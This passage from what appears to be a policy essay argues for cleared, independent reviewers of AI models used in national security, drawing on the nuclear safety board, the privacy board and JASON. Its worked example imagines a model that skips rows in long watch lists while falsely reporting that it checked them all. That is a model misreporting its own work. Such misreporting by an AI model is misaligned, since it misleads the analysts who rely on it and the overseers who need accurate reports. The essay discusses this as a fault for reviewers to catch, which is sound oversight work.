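The board also has only one member. It has not been full since 2017, and in January 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum. Its acting chairman left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the board would continue essential evaluations. But officials told GAO that without a quorum it cannot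 hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, and that after a year without one it can essentially offer only non-binding advice. The board reached that point in January 2026. Some department officials then cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering the board's requests. The White House had still not nominated enough members by November, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

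Reviewers also need operators to keep recording what goes wrong. In August 2026 the department revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others under Project Velocity, which it presented as a shift from following procedures to being accountable for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened oversight. They were concerned that the changes would eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right, the board could have fewer incident records to review even if it regained all its access.

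The board says it had the department's full cooperation for most of the past three decades, so the events of 2026 are not typical. But they show how quickly a president and a department can weaken a reviewer even if Congress has not abolished it.

### The privacy board and JASON

Deeks's model for an AI board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that examines whether counterterrorism programmes protect Americans' rights. The law directs agencies to give the board's members and staff clearances quickly. Its best-known work is a public report of January 2014 on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Cleared reviewers were thus able to publish a detailed criticism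 of a secret programme, but Edward Snowden had already leaked its existence, which made publication much easier.

Patel noted that the privacy board had reviewed one use of AI, facial recognition at airports, but thought it would need a much broader mission and more resources to oversee national security AI in general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, which left one member and no quorum. A federal judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. A safety review board with the same structure would also be vulnerable to dismissals.

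JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the government on technical questions since 1960. Many hold high clearances and work on studies together each summer. An agency could use the same arrangement to get advice from AI researchers who would never take a government job. JASON has already studied AI, and in an unclassified 2017 report it warned the Pentagon that deep learning systems were hard to verify. But JASON studies the questions that its sponsors pay for, and it does not inspect anything uninvited. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract after JASON refused to admit members whom DARPA had chosen. Another Pentagon office took over, and when the Pentagon withdrew in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration became the sponsor. Because JASON depends on willing sponsors, it is better suited to developing review methods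 than to carrying out regular inspections.

### Design choices

A developer's staff know the model best and can repair it, but they work for a company that wants the contract renewed. The agency's staff understand the operation and can join a compartment more easily, but their careers depend on the people whose work they would criticise. An independent board has the least reason to hide a fault, although its staff would take longer to learn the system. A sensible arrangement would be for developers' cleared staff to look for faults day to day and for a small independent team to check their list. That team could then spend its time on faults that the company had missed or played down.

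Having an independent employer does little to protect a reviewer if the agency under review can revoke the reviewer's clearance, as it can a whistleblower's. Congress could require that a different agency grant the clearances and that any revocation be explained in writing to the intelligence and armed services committees. It could also require the agency under review to admit a replacement within a fixed time, so that the review continues even if the original reviewer never regains clearance.

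Reviewers need access to logs more than to meetings, because a wrong answer may leave no trace except in the record of what the user asked and what the model replied. Agencies need to keep these records, and reviewers need to be able to choose which ones they read. The safety board's experience suggests that the law should expressly cover drafts, internal databases and test results, and should say who settles disputes over jurisdiction. Access to compartments is harder to arrange, because the number of people with access has to stay small. But two reviewers with access to ten compartments could see patterns that nobody inside a single compartment could, especially when a fault is rare and evenly spread.

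The case for letting reviewers halt use of a model is strongest when people will rely on it before anyone has time to investigate. The Navy's submarine safety certificates work this way, but a submarine awaiting certification is in harbour, not in combat. Switching off a model during a battle could kill the soldiers who rely on it, and the reviewer may not know what they would use instead. One compromise would be to let reviewers block new deployments and updates, and suspend a model already in use unless the commander overrules them in writing. The commander would keep control, but an inspector general could examine the written override.

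A reviewer who finds a fault should normally have a duty to tell the developer and every agency that uses the model, because the agencies need to know what to avoid until the fault is fixed. Without this duty, the reviewer would have to ask permission each time, and the agency could block a warning by not replying. The warning should go out after a short period unless a named official objects in writing to particular details.

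Publishing an unclassified summary would let outsiders check whether the reviewers were doing anything. It could give the number and kinds of faults, how long repairs took and how often agencies refused access. Similarly, Congress requires officials to consider declassifying the most significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Patel argues that the published versions have made it much easier to judge whether the surveillance was lawful. The summaries would still omit a lot, and an agency might argue that publishing even the number of faults would show an enemy how much it depended on AI.

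### A worked example: the skipped rows

Suppose an intelligence agency, the army and the Energy Department all use the same commercial model. Inside one of the intelligence agency's compartments, analysts ask it to compare long lists of ship movements with a watch list. A cleared reviewer sampling the logs notices that the model skips rows in lists of more than about 400 rows but reports checking them all. One of the skipped rows contained a ship the agency was looking for. An analyst found the ship two days later by other means, so this was a near miss.

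The reviewer cannot take the list out of the compartment, so she makes a harmless substitute: a list of 500 invented library books, with 20 marked as overdue. She asks the model to find the overdue books. It finds 16 and states that there are no others. This reproduces the fault without using anything secret, and she can choose how much to tell each person.

| Who | What the reviewer can share |
|---|---|
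| Analysts in the compartment | Everything, including the dates affected, so that they can recheck old lists |
| Other staff at the intelligence agency | The model missed an entry in a real watch-list check, but not which ship or how the agency tracked it |
| The developer's cleared engineers | The library list, the model's version and settings, and the original log if an official agrees that they need it |
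| The army and the Energy Department | The version affected, the length at which errors begin, and advice to split long lists and count the rows |
| The inspector general and the intelligence committees | The near miss, how long the fault lasted and whether anyone delayed the warning |
| The developer's other staff | The library list and the fault, without naming the agency |
| The public, including civilian customers | After the repair, a notice that the model skipped rows in long lists |

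The agency might object that a smuggler who learned of the fault could hide a ship near the end of a very long list. This is a good reason to repair the model before telling the public, but not to keep the army uninformed. The repair would also be urgent, because a hospital might be using the same model to check its stock against a list of recalled medicines. If the repair took months, the reviewer would have to weigh the risk to the hospital's patients against the risk from smugglers, and might ask the developer to warn its customers to split long lists.

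Sharing would be much harder if the library list did not trigger the fault. This could happen if the agency had adapted its version of the model using secret documents, or if the error occurred only with the codes in its ship reports. Only cleared engineers could then investigate, and other users might receive a limit without a proper explanation. The reviewer should at least tell them that the limit prevents missed entries, so that they do not misunderstand it the way Chernobyl's operators misunderstood theirs.

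Specialists have already shared safety information drawn from classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration tested what Claude could reveal about nuclear weapons, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without access to the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations. That work concerned misuse by the public, but a reviewer with a clearance could use the same method to describe a malfunction without revealing secrets.

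### Objections and replies

Every additional person who knows a secret could leak it, and a reviewer with access to ten compartments would be a tempting target for foreign spies. Agencies could reduce the risk by making reviewers read logs on site and keeping operational details out of the central list of faults. The safety board's decades of public reports suggest that reviewers can describe hazards without revealing weapon designs. But for a very sensitive compartment, the remaining risk might outweigh the benefit of finding a minor fault.

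Commanders may also fear delay. In its March 2026 memo, the Energy Department told staff they could disregard the board's attempts to direct operations in real time, which suggests these attempts had caused friction. Most log reviews would happen after the work was done, so they need not slow it down. Only a power to halt use would directly delay operations, and an override would limit that delay.

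Reviewers could become too friendly with the people they review, especially if they hoped to work for an AI company later. Fixed terms and a ban on working for the developers for a few years after leaving would help, although the ban would also discourage some good candidates. The safety board's disputes with the Energy Department suggest that the board had not become too friendly with the department. A government hostile to oversight has easier ways to weaken it than winning reviewers over, such as leaving their seats empty.

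A reviewer who cannot speak publicly could do more harm than no reviewer. Officials could assure the public that independent experts had examined a model, while the experts could not reveal that they had found serious faults or seen only half the logs. For the safety board, the law partly addresses this problem by requiring it to report the secretary's refusals of access to Congress every six months. The public knows about the 2026 refusals largely because of that rule. AI reviewers could have a similar duty to publish how many of their requests were refused and how many serious faults remain unrepaired. They should also be able to say publicly that an official has misrepresented their findings, even if they cannot explain how.

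The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division were empty in early 2026, and people who understand how language models fail can earn far more at the companies that make them. The safety board has slightly more than one employee per facility. At that ratio, the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI would require over 400 people. Many of those uses are presumably much less dangerous than a plutonium plant, so the real need would be smaller.

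Reading logs also takes a lot of time. Suppose a fault randomly affects one task in 1,000 and a reviewer always recognises it. The chance of finding at least one example in n tasks is 1 − 0.999^n.

For 500 tasks, 1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39, or 39%.

For 3,000 tasks, 1 − 0.999^3000 = 0.95, or 95%.

At ten minutes a task, reading the logs of 3,000 tasks would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Reviewers could reduce this by using another model to pick out suspicious answers and by concentrating on uses that might get someone killed. But the screening model might have the same blind spots as the model under review, so reviewers should read some of the remaining logs themselves.

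### Which past failures reviewers could have caught

Cleared reviewers would have helped most when someone had recorded a problem but nobody independent had read the record. The judgements below assume that reviewers had the safety board's legal access and that the agencies respected it.

| Failure | Would cleared reviewers probably have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Leaking drums, Rocky Flats | Yes, by 1962 at the latest, because the corrosion was visible and in the files |
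| Procedures that made water a last resort, Rocky Flats, 1969 | Yes, if they had compared them with the report on the 1957 fire |
| Unsafe storage and missing inventories, Hanford, 1985–86 | Yes, by reading Casey Ruud's audits |
| Reactor incidents unknown to headquarters, Savannah River | Yes, because they could have read the plant's own records |
| Heat shields missing from the B-29 that crashed in 1948 | Possibly, if they had inspected that aircraft |
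| Shutdown system that could increase power, Chernobyl | Possibly, if they had seen both the designers' files and the operators' rules |
| Falsified steel tests for submarines | Probably not, unless they had tested the steel themselves |
| Foam damage to the shuttle Columbia | They would have had nothing to discover, because NASA already knew |

The Green Run at Hanford is not in the table because it was a deliberate release. Reviewers could have objected beforehand, but the Air Force wanted the test and might well have gone ahead.

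Finding a problem would not always have been enough to get it fixed. Reviewers with the safety board's powers could not have ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to move the drums at Rocky Flats, but they could have demanded a written plan and published a report on the leak. Coloradans could then have started asking about the drums years earlier.

The drums also stayed in place for a decade, so an inspector who arrived years late could still have seen them. A model's false summary would be visible only in the log, and if the agency deleted its logs after 30 days, a reviewer who arrived later would find no record of it.
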